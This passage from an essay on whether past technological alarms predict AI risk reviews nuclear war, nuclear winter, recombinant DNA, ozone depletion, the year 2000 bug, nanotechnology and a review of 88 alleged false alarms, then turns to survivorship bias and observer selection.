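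Mueller mostly accepts the second explanation. After the Second World War, he argues, leaders already knew how destructive great wars were, and the Soviet Union never seriously considered attacking Western Europe. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who studied the Warsaw Pact's plans and found that they all assumed NATO would start the war. If he is right, the threat of nuclear retaliation was not needed to deter a Soviet attack. Mueller believes nuclear weapons spread slowly because they are expensive, provoke neighbouring countries and are almost useless in war.

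He argues that either people exaggerated the danger or humanity has been astonishingly lucky, but there are possibilities in between. Two hostile powers have had the bomb since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10 percent in each of the 77 years since then, we would have had about one chance in 3,000 of avoiding it, so forecasts as confident as Snow's or Morgenthau's do look badly overstated. At 1 percent a year, however, the chance of avoiding war would have been 46 percent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against near-certain doom, but only weak evidence about whether the risk is 1 percent a year or 0.1 percent.

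Mueller's case is also mainly about deliberate attack. Several of the most alarming episodes of the Cold War involved mistakes:

- In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding.
- On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small signalling charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain wanted to arm it, and another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to talk him out of it.
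- On November 9, 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found nothing.
- On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

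Each of these episodes could have ended in disaster if one person or part had behaved differently, which suggests that the yearly risk was well above zero. But each ended safely, in 1979 because officers had other instruments to consult, as the designers intended. A long list of near misses could mean that the system was fragile, or that it had many layers of safeguards and rarely lost more than a few at once. To tell which, we would need to know how many safeguards remained in each case. Petrov's superiors, for example, might also have doubted an attack by only five missiles.

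The third explanation credits people who took the danger seriously. Newell Street's *On AI Doom* surveys past fears of technology and finds only one, the fear of nuclear weapons, that lasted for decades and troubled experts as the fear of AI has. The essay attributes the good outcome to an enormous diplomatic effort, and does not treat it as a reason to assume that such problems solve themselves.

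A fair test needs evidence of what would have happened without the effort, and some exists for the spread of weapons. Sweden ran a weapons programme for years before giving it up in the 1960s. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on American protection, to stop theirs. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them, mainly because its own situation had changed. The Swedish, South Korean and Taiwanese cases suggest that without treaties, pressure and alliances there would have been somewhat more nuclear states, but well under 50. *Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)* reaches a similar judgement about Mueller's book, concluding that he probably gives too little credit to control measures, "but not by a ton".

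The evidence about war is much weaker, because nobody can observe a Cold War without deterrence or without the hotline that Washington and Moscow installed in 1963. Churchill hoped in 1955 that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror". If he was right, the weapons were both the danger and part of the protection from it. Hatz reports a related argument that the superpowers could agree on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each could destroy the other. Even Mueller grants that a healthy respect for the danger led governments to adopt better strategy and safety practices, which means some of the fear was useful.

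Nielsen points to a difficulty that affects every case of this kind. A strong enough argument that something threatens humanity will probably make people act to prevent it, so the better a warning is, the more it may later look like a false alarm.

It helps to score claims of different strength separately. Snow and Morgenthau were too confident, and Kennedy's numbers were too high even allowing for the condition he attached. The more modest claim, that nuclear weapons created a serious risk of a war that would kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, should count as a true alarm. The mechanism worked, thousands of weapons were ready for use within minutes, and on a few occasions the decision whether to use them depended on one or two officers.

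The outcome could also still change. DW reports that in 2026 more governments are again relying on nuclear weapons for their defence, and that Finland and Sweden have sharply changed their policies since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Whether a nuclear war could end humanity

A war that killed hundreds of millions would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition if humanity could recover. So the score for existential risk depends on whether humanity could recover from a large nuclear war, which is disputed.

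Blast and fire alone could not kill everyone. Mueller explains that a one-megaton bomb has 100 times the yield of a ten-kiloton one, but its destruction extends only about six times as far. An arsenal's total explosive power therefore exaggerates the area it can destroy. In 1950 Szilard described a bomb wrapped in cobalt, which would spread long-lasting radioactive fallout and might kill all life. Nobody is known to have built one, and Palladium objects that winds would scatter the fallout too unevenly to cover the globe.

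Since the 1980s, nuclear winter has been the main candidate. Burning cities would send up sooty smoke. Sunlight would heat the soot and make it rise into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and it would dim the sun for years. Harvests would fail even in countries that were not bombed. In 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that more than 2 billion people could starve after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

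Palladium rejects the idea of nuclear winter entirely. It argues that activist scientists built the models to frighten world leaders, and that events have since contradicted those models. Some had predicted that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells would rise into the stratosphere in 1991, but it did not. Smoke from Canadian wildfires did reach the stratosphere in 2017, but it disappeared faster than the models implied.

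The modellers' motives have no bearing on how soot behaves, and the fires are mixed evidence. The Kuwaiti wells were scattered across a desert and burned far less intensely than a city would. The Canadian smoke did absorb sunlight and rise many kilometres, the step sceptics had most doubted, and some of it stayed up for months. Its faster disappearance suggests that a nuclear winter might be shorter than the models predict, though wildfire smoke contains less black soot than smoke from a burning city probably would.

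The better objection is about how much soot would get that high. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock and others replied that the simulated district contained too little fuel to represent a dense South Asian city. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found large uncertainties in the steps from targets to fires to smoke to climate.

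Extinction looks unlikely even on the most pessimistic of these estimates. In Xia and Robock's worst case, more than a billion people would survive, many of them in places such as Australia that could still feed themselves. Newell Street also calls it fairly certain that today's arsenals could not kill everyone. If the standard is extinction alone, the fear of nuclear war was probably a false alarm, and would have been even if war had broken out.

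Under Bostrom's broader definition, the answer depends on whether the survivors could rebuild. Palladium notes that Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki took only about a decade to pass their pre-war populations. But those cities could get food, fuel and machinery from a mostly intact world, and the survivors of a full-scale nuclear war might have no such source.

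## Warnings about genes, nanotechnology, ozone and the year 2000 bug

As with the nuclear forecasts, it is hard to tell whether a warning was right once people have acted on it, because the outcome can be the same either way. If a surgeon removes a suspicious mole and the patient stays healthy, nobody can know from that whether the mole would have turned into cancer.

Evidence can sometimes settle whether a warning about a technology was correct, much as a laboratory can settle whether a mole is cancerous by examining the tissue. The swine flu scare of 1976 is an unusually clear case. Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill that January with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and experts believed that no new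 strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million of some 200 million Americans were vaccinated before health officials suspended the programme in December, when the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease called Guillain-Barré syndrome.

The epidemic never came. Vaccination can't explain this, because most Americans had not been vaccinated and the strain did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The alarm was false, though Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was plainly wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. Two studies had suggested that the virus was milder than people feared. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. An American study on monkeys also suggested mild disease.

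A tester can check a heeded warning by looking at places that ignored it, measurements of the hazard itself, or what happened when people later dropped their precautions. Without any of this evidence, the right score for the warning is "unknown".

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes from person to person. Berg postponed the experiment.

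In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They admitted that they had little data and were judging a potential rather than a demonstrated danger. As Newell Street points out, they did not really fear extinction.

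About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume. They matched the safeguards to the estimated danger of each experiment, from ordinary bench precautions to sealed laboratories, and called for using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They also agreed that a few of the most worrying experiments should still not be done. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded.

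No epidemic followed, but at that point nobody could have proved whether the safeguards had prevented one or there had never been any danger.

In later experiments, volunteers drank large doses of the laboratory strain of *E. coli* and got rid of it within days, so an escaped bacterium was unlikely to settle in anyone's gut. In a sealed laboratory, a team at the National Institutes of Health put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the viral DNA was far less infectious inside bacteria than in the virus itself. The Institutes began to relax the rules that year. Thousands of laboratories have since done this kind of work on ordinary benches, and nobody has traced an outbreak to it.

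The alarm was therefore false for the experiments that worried people most. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere could work out their answer on paper, but the biologists had to do the kind of experiments they feared. They still had a good reason to build the sealed laboratories first.

The score also depends on how broadly the tester words the warning. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s came back and spread around the world. It was so similar to the old strain that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The warning that careless biological research could start an epidemic therefore looks much more accurate than the narrower warning about recombinant bacteria, which still counts as a false alarm because nobody had spliced genes to make the 1977 strain. A tester who already knows about 1977 can determine the score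 by choosing which wording to test.

### Ozone

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled a replacement gas and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable. It was one of the chlorofluorocarbons, compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that manufacturers later also used in spray cans and foam.

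None of the general arguments would have given anyone in 1930 a reason to worry about this gas. A better refrigerant would not transform society or speed up history. It didn't start a dangerous race, help anyone build weapons or give anyone the power to impose their values. Chemists understood the molecule well, so it wasn't a black box, and the agent arguments don't apply because a gas has no goals. A tester could get a warning from the argument from large impacts by treating the gas as part of refrigeration as a whole, which did change what people ate and where they could live comfortably, but that warning would have had nothing to do with ozone.

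Chlorofluorocarbons hardly react with anything, which made them both attractive and dangerous. Even James Lovelock, who detected them in the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, wrote with two colleagues in 1973 that their presence was no conceivable hazard.

A year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the gas eventually went. Because nothing near the ground destroys it, it drifts up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom (Cl). The atom takes part in two reactions:

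Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. In the second, that atom combines with a free oxygen atom, releasing the chlorine. Together the two reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen without using up any chlorine, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

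This argument gave reason to worry about chlorofluorocarbons but not about refrigerants in general, and researchers could work out from it what to measure. The United States banned most uses in spray cans in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing at first only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons. That same month, researchers flying from Chile into the thinned region found that ozone fell wherever chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose, which was the strongest evidence so far that chlorine was destroying the ozone. Later amendments turned the cut into a near-total ban.

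Molina and Rowland were right about how chlorine destroys ozone, but their warning was, if anything, too mild. Scientists using their theory expected a gradual loss of ozone, mostly at high altitude. Nobody had predicted the Antarctic hole, which forms because reactions on the surface of icy clouds release far more chlorine in its destructive form.

People heeded the ozone warning too, but it is easier to judge than the others because so much of the evidence is physical. Scientists have measured the chlorine in the atmosphere, the loss of ozone and the link between the two, and chlorine has declined since the ban on ozone-depleting gases. In 2009 a NASA team simulated a world that never restricted these gases. By 2065 that world had lost about two thirds of its ozone, and the summer sun in a city like Washington could burn skin in five minutes.

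Even that would probably not have caused human extinction, so by the strictest standard the arguments missed no existential danger. If the standard is whether the mechanism was real and came close to operating on a global scale, then a specific argument correctly predicted the danger to ozone and the general arguments did not. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have chosen compounds of bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. The world might then have had a severe ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for.

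Defenders of the general arguments for AI risk can't claim that those arguments identified the danger to the ozone layer. But sceptics can't take much comfort from not knowing how AI would cause harm. Midgley's gas was dangerous all along, yet nobody had a good argument that it was until 44 years after his demonstration.

### The year 2000 bug

For decades programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1935 would subtract 35 from 99 in 1999 and get 64, but in 2000 it would subtract 35 from 0 and get minus 35. Engineers worried that such errors would disrupt banks, power stations and hospitals, and popular books such as *Time Bomb 2000* predicted the collapse of society. Newell Street reports estimates that repairs cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide.

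January 1, 2000 passed with little disruption. Many people concluded that the year 2000 bug had been a hoax, while programmers replied that little went wrong because they had fixed the software in time.

The programmers were right that the flaw existed. When they set the clocks on test machines forward, programs crashed or gave wrong answers. Some faulty systems were not repaired, and their failures show what the flaw could do. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. American intelligence agencies lost information from some spy satellites for several hours. These mistakes were serious but local, and staff could correct them once they noticed.

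It is harder to say whether the year 2000 bug would have caused wider disruption without the repairs. The best evidence comes from countries that did little. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States, where the work cost about $100 billion, but they reported about as few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin concluded from such comparisons that much of the spending had been unnecessary.

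The comparison is less clear-cut than the one for swine flu. Russia depended less on computers and could more easily switch to paper. Countries that started late also benefited from the early starters' work, because Microsoft and other suppliers sold the same corrected software everywhere and engineers shared lists of safe equipment. Small businesses in rich countries make a better comparison in one respect. Surveys in 1999 found that many small American firms planned to wait until something broke, and few of them suffered much. But they relied on electricity, telephone and banking systems that other people had repaired.

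Many of the smaller repairs could probably have waited until something went wrong. There is much less evidence on whether repairs to the large shared systems could have waited, because almost every country that relied heavily on those systems had fixed them. The engineers who warned of widespread errors were right, but the writers who predicted the end of civilisation had no good evidence for it, and the failures that still occurred suggest their predictions were far off.

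### Nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things by placing atoms one at a time. He imagined an assembler that copied itself every 1,000 seconds, with each copy doing the same. After ten hours their number would have doubled 36 times, to about 69 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they never ran short of material or energy. Drexler warned that tough machines able to feed on living things could outcompete plants and bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust, a danger that became known as "gray goo".

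Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much larger audience in April 2000 with an essay in *Wired*. He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He reasoned that a nuclear bomb explodes once and requires rare materials, but a self-copying weapon might require only knowledge, so small groups could make one. He thought the breakthrough needed to build assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and he proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

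That deadline has passed, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Some scientists had always doubted that anyone could. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to put individual atoms where they were wanted. But such challenges came late. Around 1990 the journalist Simson Garfinkel attacked Drexler's chemistry in a magazine debate. The introduction to their exchange criticized people for arguing about the consequences of nanotechnology as if it were inevitable, when hardly anyone had publicly asked whether it would work.

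Drexler revised the warning himself. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that a useful nanofactory would not need free-roaming replicators. It could be a desktop box of simple machines, fixed in place and fed with prepared chemicals, and it could no more spread on its own than a printer could. Gray goo would be difficult to make and would have no commercial use, so it was very unlikely to arise by accident. Someone might still build it on purpose, but Drexler and Phoenix worried more about ordinary weapons that a nanofactory could produce cheaply and in great numbers.

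That correction did not require building an assembler. Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, similarly calculated in 2000 that replicators eating the biosphere would give off a lot of heat. If they worked slowly enough to avoid quick detection, they would need about 20 months to finish, which might leave time to respond. Living cells offer a further check, since they show that self-copying molecular machines are possible. About 2.4 billion years ago, bacteria that released oxygen transformed the atmosphere. Yet shortages of food and energy, and competition from other cells, have kept any one kind of cell from consuming everything.

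### How to score a technology that never arrived

Drexler's and Joy's warnings each combine the claim that people will build assemblers by some date with the claim that assemblers will be extremely dangerous if built. Suppose someone in 1999 gave an 80 percent chance that people would build assemblers by 2010, and a 50 percent chance that the machines would then destroy humanity, for an overall 40 percent chance of destruction. By 2011 the 80 percent estimate looks bad, but the 50 percent estimate is still untested because nobody has built assemblers.

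The second claim can't be scored because the machines haven't been built, so the tester should leave nanotechnology out of the count of hits and false alarms. The claim about arrival was tested, and it belongs on the forecaster's record. Otherwise forecasters could avoid ever being wrong by warning about machines that are always 20 years away.

The warning may also be part of the reason the technology has not arrived. Some of Drexler's supporters think that talk of gray goo frightened funders away from assemblers, and Drexler came to regret the phrase. But government funding for nanotechnology grew quickly after 2000, and most of it went to new materials and chemistry, which were expected to produce results sooner. The technical doubts therefore probably explain more than the alarm does.

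The best-known dispute over such a record concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most responsible for developing the AI risk arguments and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) discusses an essay that Yudkowsky last updated in 1999, when he was about 20. (Ben Garfinkel is an AI governance researcher, not the journalist who debated Drexler.) Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and considered its deliberate misuse virtually certain. He hoped that superintelligent AI would come first, because he saw it as the way to escape that danger. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of why Yudkowsky’s institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded, and it at first set out to build such an AI itself.

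If that is right, fear based on a false forecast about another technology led people to try to speed up AI, which Yudkowsky now expects to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky had disowned the essay long before Garfinkel wrote about it. He asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he did not share. Garfinkel concedes that it may be unfair to bring up something so old, but he thinks it is informative because the forecast was so similar to Yudkowsky's current one. Both predicted near-certain doom, soon, from an emerging technology, and few others agreed with either. Garfinkel also complains that when Yudkowsky writes about his early mistakes, he mostly explains why he took so long to worry about AI, and doesn't discuss his overconfidence about dates.

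Others objected that everyone wrote something foolish when young. Garfinkel answered that most people's foolish school essays don't lead them to found an organization and devote years to it. Another objection was that people who open up a new subject will always make more bad predictions than people who say little, so we should expect a mixed record from anyone with original ideas. That is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments but not to adopt his probabilities, which were all Garfinkel was writing about.

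Garfinkel's sample is weak evidence. He called his examples cherry-picked and later explained that he had used the first ones that came to mind. He also admitted that he had not really shown how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserve. One episode from 1999 is a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates and his confidence, but it has little bearing on the agent argument, which has different premises and other defenders. The main failing of the nanotechnology forecast also does not easily apply to AI, since nobody has built an assembler, while AI systems exist and keep getting more capable.

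### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

Most lists of false alarms come from people who already believe that false alarms are common, but Hansen and Tickner checked such lists case by case. Their review is a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a report mainly about hazards on which authorities acted too late. The editors of an earlier volume (2001) had asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution and received none they could use. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the year 2000 bug was one candidate for later study, but Hansen and Tickner did not include it among their cases.

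They set two conditions for a false alarm. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, such as with a ban or a label. Later evidence must have shown, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk. They borrowed the phrase from climate scientists, who use it for a confidence of 67 to 95 percent.

"Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health" examines 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, collected from publications, websites and interviews with experts. Most came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. The paper checks each case first against reviews by international scientific bodies, then against national ones, and uses individual journal articles only if there were no such reviews. It concludes that four of the 88 were false alarms.

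| Hansen and Tickner's judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

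The four were swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight. Saccharin had caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does so by a process that doesn't occur in people. American regulators held back food irradiation for years after the evidence showed that irradiated food was safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected the blight to ruin much of the harvest again. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

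The ozone layer is among the 28 real risks because critics had called that warning a false alarm too. But Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings* records that it was also one of the cases in the 2001 volume, all of which Hansen and Tickner describe as warnings that people failed to act on in time.

Four out of 88 understates how common false alarms are, because a case counts only if a regulator acted. That rule suits a study of regulation but not a test of arguments. The claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism were both false, but they are in the table's third row. Adding all eleven cases in that row would give 15, which is slightly too many, because one of them is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women. Some of the 32 unsettled cases may also turn out to be false alarms.

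The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox had a more basic complaint about the paper behind the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he argued that it classed many uncertain risks as "real" without any demonstrated harm. In some cases it treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, or a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. He wrote that with criteria like these, even a nonexistent risk could be classed as "real". The 2013 list partly supports his complaint, because it classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators in many countries consider it safe in normal amounts.

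Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but stand by their main result. Even allowing generously for Cox's criticism, they showed that lists of false alarms include many real hazards and many unresolved ones. That is a useful warning about the lists that sceptics of AI risk rely on. Their result doesn't support the stronger conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between", because critics chose the 88 cases to complain about, and nobody counted all the precautions that regulators have taken.

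The review also doesn't discuss extinction. Hansen and Tickner searched for cases in health and the environment, which are the agency's usual concern. Global warming and nuclear power are on their list, but only as possible threats to health or the environment. Their method probably wouldn't have worked for extinction anyway. Toxicologists could test saccharin on rats and then compare people who used it with people who didn't, but there is only one humanity, so no such comparison is possible. Gray goo would fail both of their conditions, since no regulator ever banned it and nobody has shown with high confidence that it would be harmless.

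## Which past cases count, and why survivors mislead

The examples in the dispute over AI come mostly from people who want to persuade, as did the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed. Many technologies that proved dangerous have gone out of use, and we tend to forget them. No list of past cases could include a technology that ended humanity, because nobody would be left to compile it.

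### Panics on one list, poisons on the other

Sceptics continue to appeal to history. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, opposed a pause and pointed to doomsayers' long record of error. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sees the same pattern from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws that protect established companies and discourage experiments. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, published by the Cato Institute in November, concludes from history that technology makes lives better.

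People who worry about AI cite their own set of past cases. *Regulation Works* (2026) names tobacco, leaded petrol, asbestos and the opioid OxyContin before discussing social media and AI. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) also uses leaded petrol, along with mustard gas and dynamite.

Tobacco and leaded petrol show that people can ignore a good warning for decades. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer, most of them in London hospitals, with 649 male patients who had other illnesses. Two of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Cigarette makers then paid for research designed to keep the question open, as *Regulation Works* recounts, and American packets carried no health warning until 1966. Smoking killed roughly 100 million people in the twentieth century.

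In 1921 Thomas Midgley found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped car engines from knocking. Three years later five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust from leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. An official committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

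Neither leaded petrol nor Midgley's refrigerant threatened humanity with extinction, so both are weak support for an argument about existential risk. Leaded petrol is also an awkward example for anyone who relies on the general arguments, which would not have predicted the harm from either product, even though doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous.

The same example can support opposite conclusions. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, a law firm's forecast, notes that merchants sold tobacco for centuries before health warnings appeared in the 1960s. It uses the delay as evidence that safety rules normally mature with time, and so as a reason for calm about AI, but a campaigner could cite the same delay to argue for acting sooner.

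Some collections leave out one kind of result by design. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) sorts forecasts about AI into "falsified" and "open", so it excludes forecasts that came true. One entry is Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which took 39. The entry is fair, but a reader can't learn how often AI forecasters are wrong from a collection that omits their correct forecasts.

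A few writers mix their cases. In AdamSmithWorks' *Tech Panic, Then and Now*, Judge Glock of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, discusses leaded petrol, chlorofluorocarbons and television, and asks what each scare got right and wrong. Mixing cases is better, but three are too few to reveal a pattern.

### What a fair list would need

To avoid these biases, the compiler would have to choose a rule for including cases before looking at how they turned out. The rule could be to take every new device that *Scientific American* described in certain years, since the magazine covered many inventions that later failed. The list would have to include technologies that nobody feared. Its entries should be about equally broad, so that "electricity" does not sit beside "the light bulb". Ideally, the people judging an argument's premises would read a description of each technology as it looked at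 the time, without its name, so that they could not simply recall how it turned out.

A random sample of past technologies would probably be of little use. Suppose one technology in 500 is dangerous. A sample of 100 would have an 82 percent chance of containing no dangerous technology, in which case the tester would learn only how often the argument raises false alarms.

If dangerous technologies are rare, a random sample of technologies will contain few of them. Medical researchers have the same problem with rare diseases, and Doll and Hill's method avoids it. They started with patients who already had lung cancer and compared them with similar patients who didn't. A tester could gather every technology known to have been dangerous, add a random sample of safe ones, and compare how often an argument implies danger for each group. This measures how well the argument separates dangerous technologies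 from safe ones, however rare the dangerous ones are. It can't show how rare they are, which people also want to know when they appeal to history.

Nobody seems to have published a list that meets these conditions. In one online exchange, a sceptic supposed that people had predicted harm from hundreds or thousands of technologies and had nearly always exaggerated. Another participant asked whether such a list existed, and pointed out that many people had also wrongly predicted that an invention would improve life or hardly matter. Researchers who want practical lessons tend to choose a few cases by hand. RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, for example, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. These are sensible choices for studying how governments control a technology, but nobody could use four hand-picked cases to estimate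 how often technologies turn out to be dangerous.

### The technologies we no longer use

In a 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen traced the fear of AI to the myth of Prometheus, who gave humans fire. Fire can burn down cities, he wrote, but it also kept people warm and made civilisation possible. The same year, at a public debate in Toronto, Yann LeCun listed past reactions to new technology: Socrates' objection to writing, resistance to printing by the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire, and the belief that passengers could not breathe on a train at 50 kilometres an hour.

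According to a critic of both men, their argument is that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, so they are probably overestimating the risks of AI. The critic objected that the examples that come to mind, such as fire, writing, printing and trains, are technologies that turned out to be safe enough to keep. When a fear proved justified, as with airships, people gave up the technology, and it is now easily overlooked. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of treating the cases that got through a filter as typical of all the cases that entered it.

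Looking only at surviving technologies can greatly overstate how often fears were unfounded. Suppose people feared 100 technologies, of which 60 proved safe and 40 harmful, and have since abandoned 30 of the harmful ones. Someone who looks only at the 70 still in use will find that 60 of the fears, or 86 percent, were unfounded, whereas the true figure for all 100 is 60 percent.

The critic also says the argument begs the question. If we look only at technologies that turned out to be safe, then everyone who feared them overestimated the risk, whatever their reasons. To apply that result to AI, we would have to know already that AI is safe. This objection is fair against a list of only safe technologies, but it doesn't refute a sceptic who claims that most feared technologies, including the abandoned ones, turned out to be safe. That claim could be true, and we could test it on a list of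 technologies that weren't chosen for being safe.

The filter is also less reliable than the critic suggests. Cigarettes are still sold despite the harm they do. Airships disappeared partly because hydrogen burns, as the *Hindenburg* showed in 1937, but also because aeroplanes were faster. Some fears on LeCun's list were also sound. By his account, the Church worried that printing would cost it control of doctrine, and within a century of Gutenberg's press, Protestant pamphlets had helped to split western Christianity.

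One reader of the critic's essay objected that most technologies did not start out safe, and that people made them safe by trial and error. Engines caught fire in every kind of vehicle until designers added firewalls and extinguishers, which even fighter jets carry despite the extra weight. Boilers were also dangerous at first. In 1905 one exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people, and within ten years American engineers had drawn up a national code for building them. A tester would have scored boilers as dangerous in 1905 but would score them as safe today.

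If most technologies are safe because people corrected their failures through trial and error, their record is reassuring about AI only if people can correct AI's failures in the same way. The reader accepted this and described the case for doom as the claim that an AI system might gain such an advantage that nobody gets a second try. The critic replied that one could just as easily argue from technologies that people never managed to make safe. The critic also thought existing laws might correct some of AI's harms, such as unfair refusals of credit, as trial and error did for engines.

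Survivorship among technologies matters much less, however, when the question is extinction, because the number of technologies that ended humanity is still zero after adding back airships, leaded petrol and every other abandoned invention. If extinctions are missing from the record, it is because nobody would have survived to record one.

### The worlds without historians

Imagine 3,200 planets like ours. On each one, people invent five technologies, and each technology has a 50 percent chance of wiping them out. The chance of surviving all five is one half to the fifth power, or about 3 percent, so around 100 planets survive. Historians on those planets might conclude from their own past that technology never ends civilisations, even though it ended the civilisations on the other 3,100 or so.

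Observer selection is the bias that arises because only survivors can look at the record. It bears on the common reassurance that we have survived so far. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) advises readers who hear alarming forecasts about AI to recall that we have long lived with nuclear weapons that could destroy us. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) note that some sceptics cite the absence of any catastrophe on this scale so far. They consider it shaky to predict AI's safety from the past.

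Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the bias could be. In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as the eruption of a supervolcano happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among worlds that still have observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

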